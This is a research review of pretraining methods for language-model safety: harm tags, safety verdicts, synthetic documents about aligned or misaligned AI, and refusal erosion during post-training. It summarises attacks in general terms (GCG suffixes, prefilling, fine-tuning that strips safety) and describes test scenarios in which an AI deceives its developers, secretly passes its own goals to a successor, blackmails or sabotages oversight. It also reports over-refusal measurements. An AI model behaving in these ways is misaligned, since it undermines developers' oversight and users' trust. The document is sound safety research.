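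Rewriting is meant partly to keep facts that filtering would lose, but the ability scores don't show this benefit. The model trained only on safe text did about as well on average as the one trained on unfiltered text, and the models trained with rewritten text did slightly worse than both on TriviaQA. Either the removed pages contained few facts that these tests cover, or the rewriting lost some of those facts.

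The team also tested whether harm tags have to be in the pretraining data. After benign fine-tuning, a model pretrained with tags had an attack success rate of about 8 percent, compared with about 30 percent for a model that had standard pretraining and was given tags only during instruction tuning. This comparison probably overstates the value of early tags, because the 8 percent figure matches the full method, which also includes rewritten text and refusals, while the other model apparently had neither in pretraining.

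The researchers tested for over-refusal with 300 harmless but sensitive requests from PHTest and found no clear increase, but elsewhere in the paper they mention a modest loss of helpfulness from over-refusal.

### When to introduce the new data

Several members of the team then asked whether this material has to be there from the start. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), they again trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. Three models switched from only safe text to a mix that included the rewritten text, refusals and, in one version of the experiment, tagged unsafe text. They switched after 0, 20 or 60 percent of the tokens. A fourth model, which the researchers label 100 percent, never switched, which amounts to filtering throughout.

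They generated answers with both ordinary sampling and SafeBeam. Ordinary sampling drew each token from the 10 most probable, and they averaged its results over five rounds. SafeBeam used 10 beams and involves no randomness.

| Test | Best start, ordinary sampling | Best start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After benign fine-tuning | about 20% | 0% |
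| Adversarial suffixes | no clear difference | 20% or 60% |

Under ordinary sampling, a model given the safety material only after 20 or 60 percent of the tokens looks safer than one given it throughout. Decoding with SafeBeam reverses that order. The checkpoints, prompts and grader are the same, so the decoding method alone causes the reversal. Adding a label to the prompt had a similar effect in Prabhumoye and colleagues' experiment.

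These differences vary a lot in size between stages. The vertical axis of the researchers' plots runs to 35 percent for base models and 60 percent after benign fine-tuning, but only to 6 percent after instruction tuning. The instruction-tuned models are therefore ranked on small differences, as in the original experiment.

The paper is inconsistent about which starting point works best when models are tested with ordinary sampling after benign fine-tuning. The detailed results point to roughly 20 percent, the caption of the corresponding plot and the conclusion give 0 or 20 percent, and the summary of the results gives 20 or 60 percent. Only 20 percent appears in all four places.

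Safe-only training produced the least safe base model under ordinary sampling. This supports adding rewritten text and refusals, but it isn't independent evidence that filtering is worse than doing nothing, because Sam and colleagues did not include a model trained on unfiltered text. That claim still depends on the 5-point gap in the earlier experiment.

The last row of the table gives results for GCG, an algorithm that searches for a string of tokens to append to a harmful request so that the model begins its answer with "Sure". The researchers ran 500 steps of this search against each model. With SafeBeam, models that started at 20 or 60 percent resisted the attack much better than the one that started at 0 percent. So even with the same decoding method, the best starting point depends on whether the request is plain or adversarial. The researchers call this result surprising and don't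 explain it.

### Why the decoding method might matter

SafeBeam depends on how well the model predicts the harm tag. A model trained on tagged text from the beginning has had more training on this prediction, so it should better identify which candidates to discard. Ordinary sampling doesn't use the model's tag predictions.

Starting early may also have a drawback. Tagging leaves the unsafe text in the corpus, so a model that starts at 0 percent sees more harmful text than one that starts later. That could make its ordinary output worse while giving SafeBeam a clearer signal, much as 4chan text made a model more toxic when untreated but easier to steer. Sam and colleagues prefer another explanation, that a model which first absorbs general, safe text may learn safety more durably. Comparing the tagged and untagged versions of the experiment under ordinary sampling would help separate these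 explanations, because only the tagged version contains the extra unsafe text.

The researchers also trained linear probes on the models' activations at the last token of each text. They trained each probe on 500 safe and 500 unsafe examples, labeled by GPT-4o-mini, and measured how well it separated new ones. In the final layer, earlier starts gave better separation in both the base and the instruction-tuned models. The effect was slight without harm tags and clearer with them. The first and middle layers showed similar trends but weaker separation.

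The linear probe results therefore support starting at 0 percent, as do the SafeBeam results on plain requests, but the results from ordinary sampling do not. A model can clearly represent the difference between safe and unsafe text and still produce more unsafe text if the decoding method doesn't use that difference. The agreement between the probes and SafeBeam is also weaker evidence than it seems, because predicting a tag that appears only in unsafe text is close to the task the linear probe performs, so more tagged training should improve both.

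### More safety data or earlier safety data?

An earlier start also means more safety data. The model that starts at 0 percent trains on the new mix for all 600 billion tokens, compared with 480 billion when the start is at 20 percent and 240 billion at 60 percent. Sam and colleagues describe the underlying data as fixed in the abstract, but they acknowledge in an appendix that some models saw more rewritten text and refusals than others. They say their results do not control for the number of tokens from each source, and they leave the best order as an open question.

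The advantage of starting at 0 percent with SafeBeam could come entirely from the larger number of tagged examples. But more safety data can't easily explain why later starts did better under ordinary sampling, since those models had less of it. Under ordinary sampling, either the order of the data matters or too much safety data makes the results worse.

Korbak and colleagues' main comparison of early and late feedback had the same problem. In another experiment, safety text had an advantage when it came last.

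Noise is also a concern because the five rounds of sampling don't capture variation between pretraining runs. Each run took 32 H100 GPUs six to seven days, or about 5,000 GPU-hours, so repeating them all would take a lot of compute. The same reversal appears before instruction tuning, after it, and after benign fine-tuning, which makes it more believable. However, all three comparisons start from the same pretrained models, so an unusually good or bad run would affect all three.

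Starting early did not make the models noticeably less helpful. On harmless requests from Alpaca, models that started earlier complied slightly more often under ordinary sampling. With SafeBeam, they refused slightly more often, but the answers they gave were more helpful. Most Alpaca requests are plainly harmless, so this is an easier test of over-refusal than the sensitive questions in PHTest.

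### Adding safety verdicts to the text

A harm tag at a random position can appear before the harmful words it is supposed to mark. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, give each judgment a fixed place instead. Their method, Safety Reflection Pretraining, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. (This team is not the one behind the 4chan experiment.)

The researchers split each document into segments of up to about 100 words, breaking up a sentence only if it is too long for one segment. A small classifier, Qwen3Guard, labels each segment either "Safe" or "Unsafe" with a category such as violence, and the researchers insert the label right after the segment. After an "Unsafe" label, they end the text with a marker so the model learns to stop. The example answers used in instruction tuning contain the same kind of labels, and each answer begins with a label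 for the user's request. The finished model therefore checks its own answer as it writes, using ordinary decoding.

MedSafetyWorld is an artificial world of drugs and their effects, built to show why safe data might not be enough. A sentence such as "drug B leads to heart failure" counts as harmless, because a patient may need to know about side effects. A sentence that starts from heart failure and names a drug to cause it counts as harmful. A model trained only on the harmless sentences may still be able to work backward to the harmful ones.

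They trained small models on about 2.5 billion tokens from this world and attacked them in two ways. One was a prefilling attack, which writes the first words of the model's answer, here either "the" or a false "Safe" verdict. The other was benign fine-tuning. These are the attack success rates.

| Treatment of harmful sentences | Prefilling | Benign fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
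| Rewritten with a warning | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Removed, with verdicts added | 7.6% | 2.2% |

Removing every mention of a harmful effect brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.5 to 53.9 percent. With verdicts, that accuracy was 75.0 percent.

Here rewriting did worse than filtering, the opposite of what Maini and colleagues found on web text. This is probably because a warning doesn't help much when the harm lies in a specific fact. If the rewritten sentence still connects the drug to heart failure, the model learns the connection anyway. This fits the earlier contrast between dangerous knowledge and harmful tone. But because the artificial world was designed to have harmless facts imply harmful ones, the results don't show how often this happens with real text.

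For the main experiment, Li, Tang and colleagues pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. They compared their method to SafeLM, the model Maini and colleagues released, and to the same setup without verdicts. All three almost never complied with direct harmful requests. The model with verdicts had the lowest attack success rate under prefilling and GCG attacks.

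Fine-tuning produced larger differences. After training on harmful questions and answers, the standard model and SafeLM both complied with more than 75 percent of harmful requests, and SafeLM with SafeBeam still complied with more than 60 percent. The model with verdicts complied with 7 percent, and with none after benign fine-tuning. SafeLM is a loose comparison because its pretraining and instruction data were different, but the standard model is a proper control.

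### Pretraining or post-training?

To test whether verdicts also help without any change to pretraining, the researchers trained another model that saw them only during instruction tuning. It held up about as well under benign fine-tuning as the model that had also seen verdicts in pretraining. Under harmful fine-tuning, it quickly lost the habit of checking, which the other model kept for longer.

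Pretraining with verdicts also made the model better at spotting unsafe answers. It caught 91.2 percent of them, compared with 80.4 percent when the verdicts came only in instruction tuning. But 5.1 percent of the answers it flagged were actually safe, up from 2.3 percent.

These results depend on the developer controlling how others use the model. In the fine-tuning tests, the researchers mixed about 30 of each model's original instruction examples into the attacker's data. For the model with verdicts, they also changed the chat format so that every answer had to begin with a verdict. A company can take both measures if it offers fine-tuning through its own service, but the developer of an open-weight model can't. Removing them raised the attack success rate of the model with verdicts from 0 to 20.8 percent after benign fine-tuning and from 7.0 to 79.5 percent after harmful fine-tuning.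 The 79.5 percent rate is about as bad as the standard model's, even though the standard model was tested with the mixed-in examples.

The method stayed ahead in models from 135 million to 4 billion parameters. But among models trained on verdicts only during instruction tuning, larger ones were much better at recognizing unsafe text, so pretraining on verdicts may add less in larger models. The researchers suggest that a large model might need verdicts only in a later part of the pretraining data, which would cost less, but they did not test a later start.

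## Text about AI systems: eleven data mixes before and after post-training

Pretraining data also contains a lot of text about AI, from science fiction to research on how AI systems might deceive people. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Cameron Tice, Puria Radmard and colleagues varied this text and then gave every model the same post-training. Adding documents about well-behaved AI made the models choose far fewer harmful actions, both before and after post-training. Adding documents about misbehaving AI throughout pretraining made the base model do slightly worse than one trained on ordinary data, but after both were post-trained, it did better.

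### Self-fulfilling misalignment

Developers train an assistant to act as an AI and often tell it in the prompt that it is one. Much of what the model has learned about AIs comes from its pretraining data. If the AIs in that data often lie to their developers or resist being shut down, the model may treat this as typical AI behavior and act the same way. Tice and colleagues call this self-fulfilling misalignment, a term they take from a 2025 essay by the researcher Alex Turner. Misalignment here includes deceiving people, seeking power and deliberately underperforming on tests.

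They also define an alignment prior, p(behavior | persona), as the distribution over aligned and misaligned behavior that a base model draws from when a prompt gives it a particular persona. Post-training starts from this distribution, so a better prior might lead to a better assistant.

Some researchers doubt that the effect matters much. In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, the forecasting group AI Futures Project calls pretraining a minority influence on a model's alignment. The group cites Claude 4, which mostly behaves like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be and not like the Terminator.

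### The data mixes

Every model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on about 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. The midtraining data included 1 billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to familiarize the base models with the test format. The unfiltered baseline started from the unfiltered checkpoint that O'Brien and colleagues had trained for *Deep Ignorance*.

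For the filtered mixes, the researchers used a blocklist of terms such as "superintelligence" and "The Terminator". They designed it to catch all 230 documents they had labeled as depicting misaligned AI or other non-human minds in conflict with people. The blocklist removed 9.3 percent of the pretraining data and 7.9 percent of the midtraining data, including many ordinary articles about science, software and the military.

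The added text was synthetic. For each of 2,671 test questions, language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation takes the aligned action, and about as many in which it takes the misaligned one. The documents include research papers, news stories, textbook chapters and film plots, and they explain why the AI rejected the alternative. The researchers estimate that generating all 11 billion tokens would cost $4,000 to $8,000.

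They added the documents on three schedules:

- **Throughout.** About 1 percent of the tokens in both pretraining and midtraining, or 5.5 billion tokens in total.
- **Midtraining only.** About 500 million tokens.
- **Final stage only.** An extra 1 billion tokens after midtraining, half of them synthetic and half repeated from midtraining.

On each schedule, the researchers added misaligned-AI text to the unfiltered data, and aligned-AI text to both the unfiltered and the filtered data. Including the two mixes with no added text, there were eleven mixes.

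### The test questions

Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 4,174 questions based on well-known texts about AI safety. Each describes a situation and offers two actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can either pass on the developers' goals or secretly pass on its own. The 2,671 "article" questions match the synthetic documents. The other 1,503 come from a textbook and have no matching documents, so they test whether the effect carries over to new situations.

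The score is the misalignment rate, the share of questions on which the model picks the misaligned action. The researchers averaged it over eight formats (four wordings, each with the options in both orders). Random guessing gives a rate of 50 percent.

The right answers are obvious to a capable model. GPT-5.2 had a misalignment rate below 1 percent when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99 percent when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. The questions therefore measure which kind of AI a model acts as when it answers multiple-choice questions. They are much weaker evidence about what it would do in a long task with real consequences.

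### Results before and after post-training

All eleven models went through the same post-training, based on the Olmo 3 recipe, with SFT on about 2.15 million conversations and DPO on about 260,000 preference pairs, but no reinforcement learning. The table shows misalignment rates on the article questions, with rank 1 the safest. After post-training, the researchers tested the models first with only the instructions for answering, then with the system prompt "You are a helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant" (HHH).

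| Data mix | Base model | Rank | Post-trained, instructions only | Rank | Post-trained, HHH prompt | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered + aligned text, final stage | 0.9% | 1 | 15.2% | 3 | 9.4% | 3 |
| Filtered + aligned text, midtraining | 2.3% | 2 | 20.4% | 5 | 12.6% | 5 |
| Filtered + aligned text, final stage | 2.8% | 3 | 11.9% | 1 | 12.4% | 4 |
| Filtered + aligned text, throughout | 4.2% | 4 | 15.6% | 4 | 7.3% | 1 |
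| Unfiltered + aligned text, midtraining | 6.0% | 5 | 24.2% | 6 | 13.8% | 6 |
| Unfiltered + aligned text, throughout | 9.2% | 6 | 13.2% | 2 | 9.3% | 2 |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 7 | 30.8% | 8 | 27.7% | 8 |
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 8 | 34.9% | 9 | 33.5% | 9 |
| Unfiltered + misaligned text, throughout | 50.8% | 9 | 26.9% | 7 | 20.9% | 7 |
| Unfiltered + misaligned text, midtraining | 67.2% | 10 | 44.6% | 10 | 42.3% | 10 |
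| Unfiltered + misaligned text, final stage | 73.5% | 11 | 45.7% | 11 | 42.6% | 11 |

Among the base models, adding aligned text worked far better than filtering. It also helped on the textbook questions, lowering the rate from 39.6 to 5.9 percent when used throughout training. Adding text late had the largest effects, even though the late schedules used only one-eleventh as much. More data therefore can't explain the advantage of late text in the base models, though it might explain the timing results of Korbak and colleagues.

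With instructions only, the gap between the best and worst mixes shrank from 73 to 34 points after post-training. Post-training lowered the misalignment rate of the unfiltered model and of all three models trained on misaligned text, but raised it for all six models trained on aligned text. The model with misaligned text in the final stage improved the most, by 28 points, but still ranked last.

The added text also lowered average scores on seven ability tests. After post-training, the unfiltered model averaged 49 percent, the models with aligned text added late averaged 47 percent, and the model with aligned text throughout averaged 45 percent. Most of that 4-point loss came from a few tests. On PIQA, a two-option test of physical common sense, the score fell from 66 to 55 percent, not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. Tice and colleagues consider the overall loss minor and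 say they could not measure how much these scores vary between training runs.

### How well the rankings agree

Tice and colleagues did not calculate rank correlations, but the misalignment rates in their tables make it possible to do so. Eleven mixes form 55 pairs. Between the base models and the post-trained models with instructions only, 46 pairs keep their order and 9 reverse, so Kendall's correlation is

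τ = (46 − 9)/55 ≈ 0.67

For Spearman's correlation, the distances in the order of the table are 2, 3, 2, 0, 1, 4, 1, 1, 2, 0 and 0. Their squares add up to 40, so

ρ = 1 − (6 × 40)/(11 × 120) ≈ 0.82

The base-model test therefore predicts the order after post-training fairly well, but much of the agreement comes from large differences between groups of mixes. All six mixes with aligned text rank above all the others in both tests. Among those six, 7 of the 15 pairs reverse order between the two tests, so the base-model test is almost useless for choosing between them.

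Many of these reversals could be noise. The researchers give a standard error for each rate, calculated over the eight question formats. Four of the nine reversals are clear if we require a gap of about two standard errors in both tests.

| Safer before post-training | Safer afterward | Rates before | Rates afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Unfiltered + misaligned text, throughout | 44.7% and 50.8% | 34.9% and 26.9% |
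| Filtered | Unfiltered + misaligned text, throughout | 30.9% and 50.8% | 30.8% and 26.9% |
| Filtered + aligned text, midtraining | Unfiltered + aligned text, throughout | 2.3% and 9.2% | 20.4% and 13.2% |
| Unfiltered + aligned text, midtraining | Unfiltered + aligned text, throughout | 6.0% and 9.2% | 24.2% and 13.2% |

The last pair barely qualifies, because its gap before post-training is only 3.2 points and the paper rounds the base models' standard errors to whole points. The other five reversals are all between mixes with aligned text. Three have too small a gap before post-training to qualify, and two have too small a gap afterward.

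In all four clear reversals, the model that moves ahead had the synthetic text throughout pretraining. Text added late seems to strongly affect the base model, but post-training partly removes this effect. The models with text throughout also saw eleven times as much of it, so the more lasting effect could come from the amount instead of the early start.

### Misaligned text that seems to help

Adding misaligned text throughout pretraining raised the base model's misalignment rate by 6 points over the unfiltered baseline but lowered the post-trained model's rate by 8 points. Adding the same kind of text only in midtraining or the final stage made the model worse both before and after post-training.

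The evidence that misaligned text hurts the base model is weak. On the textbook questions, the base model's rate is nearly the same with misaligned text throughout (40.1 percent) as without it (39.6 percent). The 50.8 percent rate on the article questions is about what guessing would give, so the model may have been answering at random rather than tending to misbehave. The two models trained on this text late, however, scored well above 50 percent.

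The benefit after post-training is more consistent. Across both sets of questions and four system prompts, the model with misaligned text throughout beat the unfiltered one by 8 to 21 points. The comparison with the filtered model gives better evidence of a reversal. On the textbook questions, the filtered base model had a much lower misalignment rate than the base model with misaligned text throughout (21.7 percent vs. 40.1), but after post-training its rate was higher (24.6 percent vs. 19.0). A developer choosing between these two mixes by testing the base models would probably have picked the one that produced the less safe assistant.

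All of these results come from single training runs. Each run took about 20,000 GPU-hours and cost roughly $35,000, so the researchers could not repeat them with new seeds. Magnusson and colleagues found that results on capability tests varied between runs by up to 2 points. If misalignment rates varied that much, just one of the four clear reversals on the article questions with instructions only would remain above the threshold. That reversal, the third in the table, is between two mixes with aligned text, and it would pass only narrowly. Tice and colleagues cite research suggesting that training is surprisingly stable across seeds, but they did not test this for misalignment.

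The model trained with misaligned text throughout became substantially less misaligned in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, before post-training began, although the share of misaligned documents stayed the same. Part of the shift that appears to be an effect of post-training may therefore have started earlier. The researchers found no obvious error in their set-up and have no explanation for the drop.

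If the reversal is real, one possible explanation is that the documents train the model to recognize misaligned behavior, which makes that behavior easier to train away. This resembles the entanglement explanation for the 4chan results. The documents describe both options and the reasons for choosing one, so a model trained on thousands of them may represent the choice better than the filtered model, which saw almost no text about AI in such situations. The filtered model's rate hardly changed in post-training, which fits this account. But late misaligned text describes the choice just as clearly and still left the models worse off, so recognition alone isn't enough. Linear probes or activation steering on the released models could test the idea.

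### The effect of the system prompt

With the HHH prompt, 10 of the 55 pairs reverse between the base and post-trained models. Kendall's correlation is 0.64 and Spearman's is 0.79. Six reversals are clear by the same standard, although one only just meets it. In each, the model that moves ahead again had the synthetic text throughout pretraining. The misaligned-text result becomes stronger, at 20.9 percent compared with 33.5 percent for the unfiltered model.

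The researchers also tried the prompts "You are an AI assistant" and "You are a helpful AI assistant". The eleven mixes ranked in exactly the same order under both as under the HHH prompt. The base-model prompts also said that the model was an AI, while the version with instructions only did not, but these results show that the reversals don't come from leaving out that statement.

Changing the system prompt can also reverse the ranking of two post-trained models. With instructions only, the model trained on filtered data with aligned text in the final stage scored 11.9 percent, better than the 15.6 percent for the model trained on filtered data with aligned text throughout. With the HHH prompt, the first model scored 12.4 percent and the second 7.3 percent. Both gaps are larger than two standard errors.

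The plain "AI assistant" prompt offers some direct evidence for self-fulfilling misalignment. It raised the unfiltered model's rate from 34.9 to 41.0 percent but left the filtered model's almost unchanged, at 30.8 and 31.4 percent. One would expect this if ordinary web text had taught the unfiltered model to associate AI assistants with bad behavior. However, the prompt made no difference to the model trained with misaligned text throughout, which should have had the strongest association.

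### Further fine-tuning

Maini and colleagues found that training on math problems undid much of a model's safety training. Tice and colleagues ran a similar test, training their post-trained models on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. Misalignment rates stayed close to their post-training levels, whatever the pretraining mix. Earlier research on "alignment elasticity" had suggested they might drift back toward the base models' rates.

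An early draft reported such a drift after a smaller fine-tuning run, in which the unfiltered model and the one with misaligned text seemed to return to their base rates while the others stayed aligned. The researchers dropped this claim when a larger run with slightly different data did not show the drift. The two teams also measured different things. Maini and colleagues counted harmful answers to harmful requests, which safety training directly discourages, while Tice and colleagues counted choices in scenarios that their post-training data did not cover.

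The second fine-tuning test measured emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations. The researchers trained their four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports, and GPT-4o scored their answers to general questions. All four models became misaligned on every dataset, and no pretraining mix was consistently better. After training on the risky financial advice, the model with aligned text throughout recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. O'Brien, who worked on both this project and *Deep Ignorance*, has since described follow-up work on personas that resist such training.

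Pretraining data may still affect how far misalignment spreads in some cases. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes an artificial world in which each task has an aligned and a misaligned version. The researchers varied the share of misaligned examples in pretraining, trained the model on the aligned versions, then retrained it to misbehave on one task. When that task was easy, the pretraining share had little effect on how far the misbehavior spread. When it was hard, more misaligned pretraining data led to wider spread, and the measured spread to other tasks, relative to the change on the retrained task, rose from about 0.20 to 0.37. It is unknown whether this carries over to natural language.

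### Objections to the test and the post-training

The synthetic documents closely resemble the test because the researchers generated them from the article questions, and the same model wrote the textbook questions in the same two-option format. The researchers acknowledge that this similarity may be the main reason the documents worked so well. When they instead added fiction with kind and loyal AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion, the models improved much less. Much of the text in fiction is plot and scenery, so the difference could be partly due to how much of each text is about AI behavior.

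A personality test ranked the base models differently. The filtered model scored higher than the unfiltered one on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, although it had a lower misalignment rate on the scenario questions. The researchers suspect that it had learned too little about AI systems to answer consistently, which pushed its scores toward chance. Most of the personality differences disappeared after post-training.

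The post-training safety data also matched the test poorly. It made up about 5 percent of the SFT examples and 10 percent of the DPO pairs. Most of it concerned harmful requests from users, and it did not directly teach the model to be honest with its developers or to accept oversight. Safety training aimed at those behaviors could shrink the remaining differences between the data mixes or change their ranking.

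Ordinary training can produce similar misalignment rates. With instructions only, Olmo 3 7B had a rate of 15.2 percent and OLMo 2 7B had 17.3 percent, both within the range of the six models given aligned text. These models differ in too many ways for a controlled comparison, but their scores suggest that a developer with more data and fuller post-training may gain less from synthetic documents about AI.

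Readers of the early draft raised the deeper objection that training on the positive documents might teach a model how an aligned AI appears to act without making it less likely to deceive people. An AI that only pretends to be aligned would behave just like the AIs in those documents until it had a chance to gain from misbehaving. Models of this size can't carry out complex deception, so the experiment can't settle the question.

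### A test with reasoning training

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tests the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. The researchers trained one copy on 340 million tokens of aligned documents, another on the same amount of misaligned documents, and a third on neither. All three then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training, which makes the effect of the documents easier to isolate but makes the set-up less like a finished assistant's.

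On the questions from *Alignment Pretraining*, the model trained on aligned documents did best and the one trained on misaligned documents did worst, as expected. The differences were smaller than in the original experiment, and all three models chose the aligned action more often.

On seven chat tests, which covered deception, blackmail and sabotage of oversight, both document-trained models matched or outperformed the baseline, which had no extra documents. The model trained on misaligned documents therefore ranks below the baseline on the multiple-choice questions but at or above it in chat. It outperformed the model trained on aligned documents on a benchmark of difficult moral trade-offs, but did worse than that model on the blackmail test. In tests where the models acted as agents, such as impossible coding tasks that tempt a model to cheat, the three models' averages did not differ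 significantly. Reinforcement learning had a larger effect than the documents did, which supports the AI Futures Project's view that post-training matters more.

The OpenAI researchers suggest that both kinds of documents make alignment failures more salient to the model, so it learns good behavior from fewer examples during reinforcement learning. But the documents could also make the model better at noticing when it is being tested, and the experiment did not control for this. The researchers also did not try adding the text throughout pretraining, the only schedule on which misaligned text helped in the original experiment.

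The effects of other kinds of documents may survive post-training better. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that the same alignment fine-tuning can produce different values depending on which documents a model was trained on beforehand. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed overall on whether such effects survive post-training.

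## Safety text at the end of pretraining: equal after SFT, different after DPO

In the experiments with text about AI, the models already behaved differently before post-training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) instead compared models that behaved almost the same after SFT and followed them through DPO. After SFT, a model that ended pretraining on safety text refused harmful requests about as often as one that ended on ordinary web text, but it lost much less of that refusal during DPO. It also kept refusing more harmless requests, and a harm classifier scored the two models' answers about the same.

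### Six final windows

The researchers trained six branches from an early checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B, which had been trained on about 49 billion tokens. Each branch was trained on 500 million more tokens from a single source, about 1 percent of the earlier training. The safety text contains harmful requests, unsafe draft answers, and critiques or revisions of those drafts. It has 219 million unique tokens, so the safety branch went through it 2.3 times.

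All six branches then went through the same SFT on 100,000 examples, some of which teach refusal. They next went through the same DPO on 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, the general preference dataset used in the 4chan experiment. These pairs mainly reward helpfulness, so any loss of refusal during DPO is a side effect.

Lu and colleagues repeated SFT, DPO and testing with three seeds, but they trained each final window only once, so the seeds don't capture variation between pretraining runs.

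### Refusal erosion and protection

Let R_b(θ) be the share of prompts in benchmark b that model θ refuses. For the branch with final window c, refusal erosion is

E_b(c) = R_b(c after SFT) − R_b(c after DPO)

and protection is the erosion it avoids relative to the web-text branch:

P_b(c) = E_b(web) − E_b(c)

A high refusal rate after DPO can come from a high starting point or from slow erosion. These formulas separate the two causes, but they don't distinguish useful refusals from needless ones.

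A response counts as a refusal if one of ten phrases, such as "I'm sorry", appears in its first 300 characters. This rule matched WildGuard, a classifier trained to detect refusals and harmful content, on 97 to 99 percent of responses.

They measured refusal on AdvBench, BeaverTails and the unsafe prompts in XSTest. BeaverTails was also a source for the safety text, and 196 of its 1,000 test prompts overlapped with that text. The results below exclude all overlapping prompts.

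| Test | Refusal lost, web text | Refusal lost, safety text | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 | 5.2 |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts | 51.9 | 35.7 | 16.2 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 |

The protection averages 8.2 points, with a standard deviation of 0.9 across seeds, so random variation in SFT and DPO is unlikely to explain it. About two-thirds of the protection comes from XSTest, which has only 200 unsafe prompts.

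After SFT, the web-text branch refused 89.5 percent of harmful requests and the safety-text branch refused 88.2 percent, a gap that could be due to chance (p = 0.069). Subtracting each branch's drop in refusal rate during DPO leaves about 57 percent for the web-text branch and 64 percent for the safety-text branch, which is a clear difference. The order changes, but this isn't a rank reversal because the branches were effectively tied after SFT. A developer who tested only the SFT checkpoints would have had no reason to choose the safety text.

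### How equal the branches were

The six branches match less closely after SFT than the paper suggests. Lu and colleagues say in the abstract that the branches are within about one point of each other, but in an appendix they say within a few points. None of the other five branches differs significantly from the safety-text branch, but a test with three seeds can detect only fairly large differences.

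They also ran an analysis of variance, which compares variation between branches with variation between seeds. F was 3.3 after SFT and 16.4 after DPO. The conventional 95 percent threshold for six groups of three is about 3.1, so the branches probably differed a little even before DPO.

The ability scores are poor evidence of whether the branches match, because the models are so weak. On MMLU, the safety-text branch scored 24.8 percent after SFT, about what guessing would give. HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right continuation, is more informative at this size, and the branches had similar scores on it. Across four ability tests, the safety-text branch ended 0.9 points below the web-text branch, and the gap was already present after SFT.

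### Reinforcement learning on arithmetic

The same difference appeared when the researchers replaced DPO with reinforcement learning. They rewarded the SFT models for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers between 1 and 1,000. Both models learned this about equally well, reaching 59.4 percent accuracy with web text and 58.7 percent with safety text. But refusal fell 16.9 points in the web-text model and only 6.1 points in the safety-text model.

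After training on a second task, combining given numbers to reach a target, they lost 18.2 and 10.5 points, again with almost equal accuracy. The safety text therefore didn't preserve refusal by making the model harder to train.

In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) found that similar training did not make larger models less safe. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on five sets of harmful prompts, before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics or code.

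Their theory predicts this result. If r is a type of answer to a given prompt, the ideal outcome of this training is

p(r) ∝ p₀(r) · exp(g(r)/β)

where p₀ is the original model's distribution, g(r) the chance that the answer earns the reward, and β the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. Safety changes only if safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt differ in their chance of earning the reward. An arithmetic reward gives no credit to any answer to a harmful request, so refusal should stay the same.

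It clearly didn't in the 1-billion-parameter models. One likely reason is that the theory treats each prompt separately, while a real update changes parameters that all prompts share. A larger model might separate arithmetic and refusal more. The two teams' measures also differed. Cho and colleagues graded how harmful the answers were, while Lu and colleagues counted refusals. A weak model can stop refusing without giving useful harmful answers.

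### Which text protects refusal

The other four branches show whether any specialized or carefully selected text would have had the same effect.

| Final window | Content | Protection compared with web text |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM | Web pages chosen with a different filter | None |
| Normative | Rules for AI models, alignment essays, feedback and value surveys | Slight on AdvBench and XSTest, negative on BeaverTails |
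| Math | Mathematical web pages | None |
| Synthetic | Computer-generated educational text | Strong on XSTest, some on BeaverTails, weak on AdvBench |
| Safety | Harmful requests, unsafe drafts and critiques | Positive on all three |

The normative text contains more refusal phrases than the safety text but gives no consistent protection, so copying refusals from the corpus can't easily explain the result.

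The result for synthetic educational text is harder to explain. After DPO, the overall refusal rate of the branch trained on it was not significantly different from the safety-text branch's (p = 0.59). The researchers treat this as a partial exception, but it weakens the claim that the content has to be about safety. Perhaps generated educational text resembles the SFT answers in style, and that alone helps the model keep what it learned in SFT.

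Lu and colleagues suggest that refusals based on reasoning about harm are harder to remove than stock refusal phrases. They counted keywords in samples of 4,000 documents from each corpus, and the safety text stood out for its harmful scenarios and critiques. These counts fit their suggestion but don't test it.

Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, tested a related idea by changing the refusals in fine-tuning instead of the pretraining text. Models learned a fixed refusal within about 100 steps, as quickly as an unrelated fixed sentence. The size of the output-layer gradient, which measures how strongly an example would change that layer's parameters, was 58.6 for a fixed refusal, 54.4 for an arbitrary string, and only 7.3 for natural answers that explained the problem with the specific request. A stock refusal therefore seems to be a narrow pattern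 that fine-tuning has to impose on the model.

Models trained on natural answers were safer after further fine-tuning, but mostly because they were safer to begin with. With Qwen2.5 7B, further fine-tuning raised the share of harmful responses on AdvBench by 26 points after training on hard refusals (from 49 to 75 percent) and by 30 points after training on natural answers (from 29 to 59 percent). With Mistral 7B, the rises were 63 and 60 points, respectively. Natural answers led to a clearly smaller rise only in the third setup, which used BeaverTails as the safety data (26 points compared with 38).

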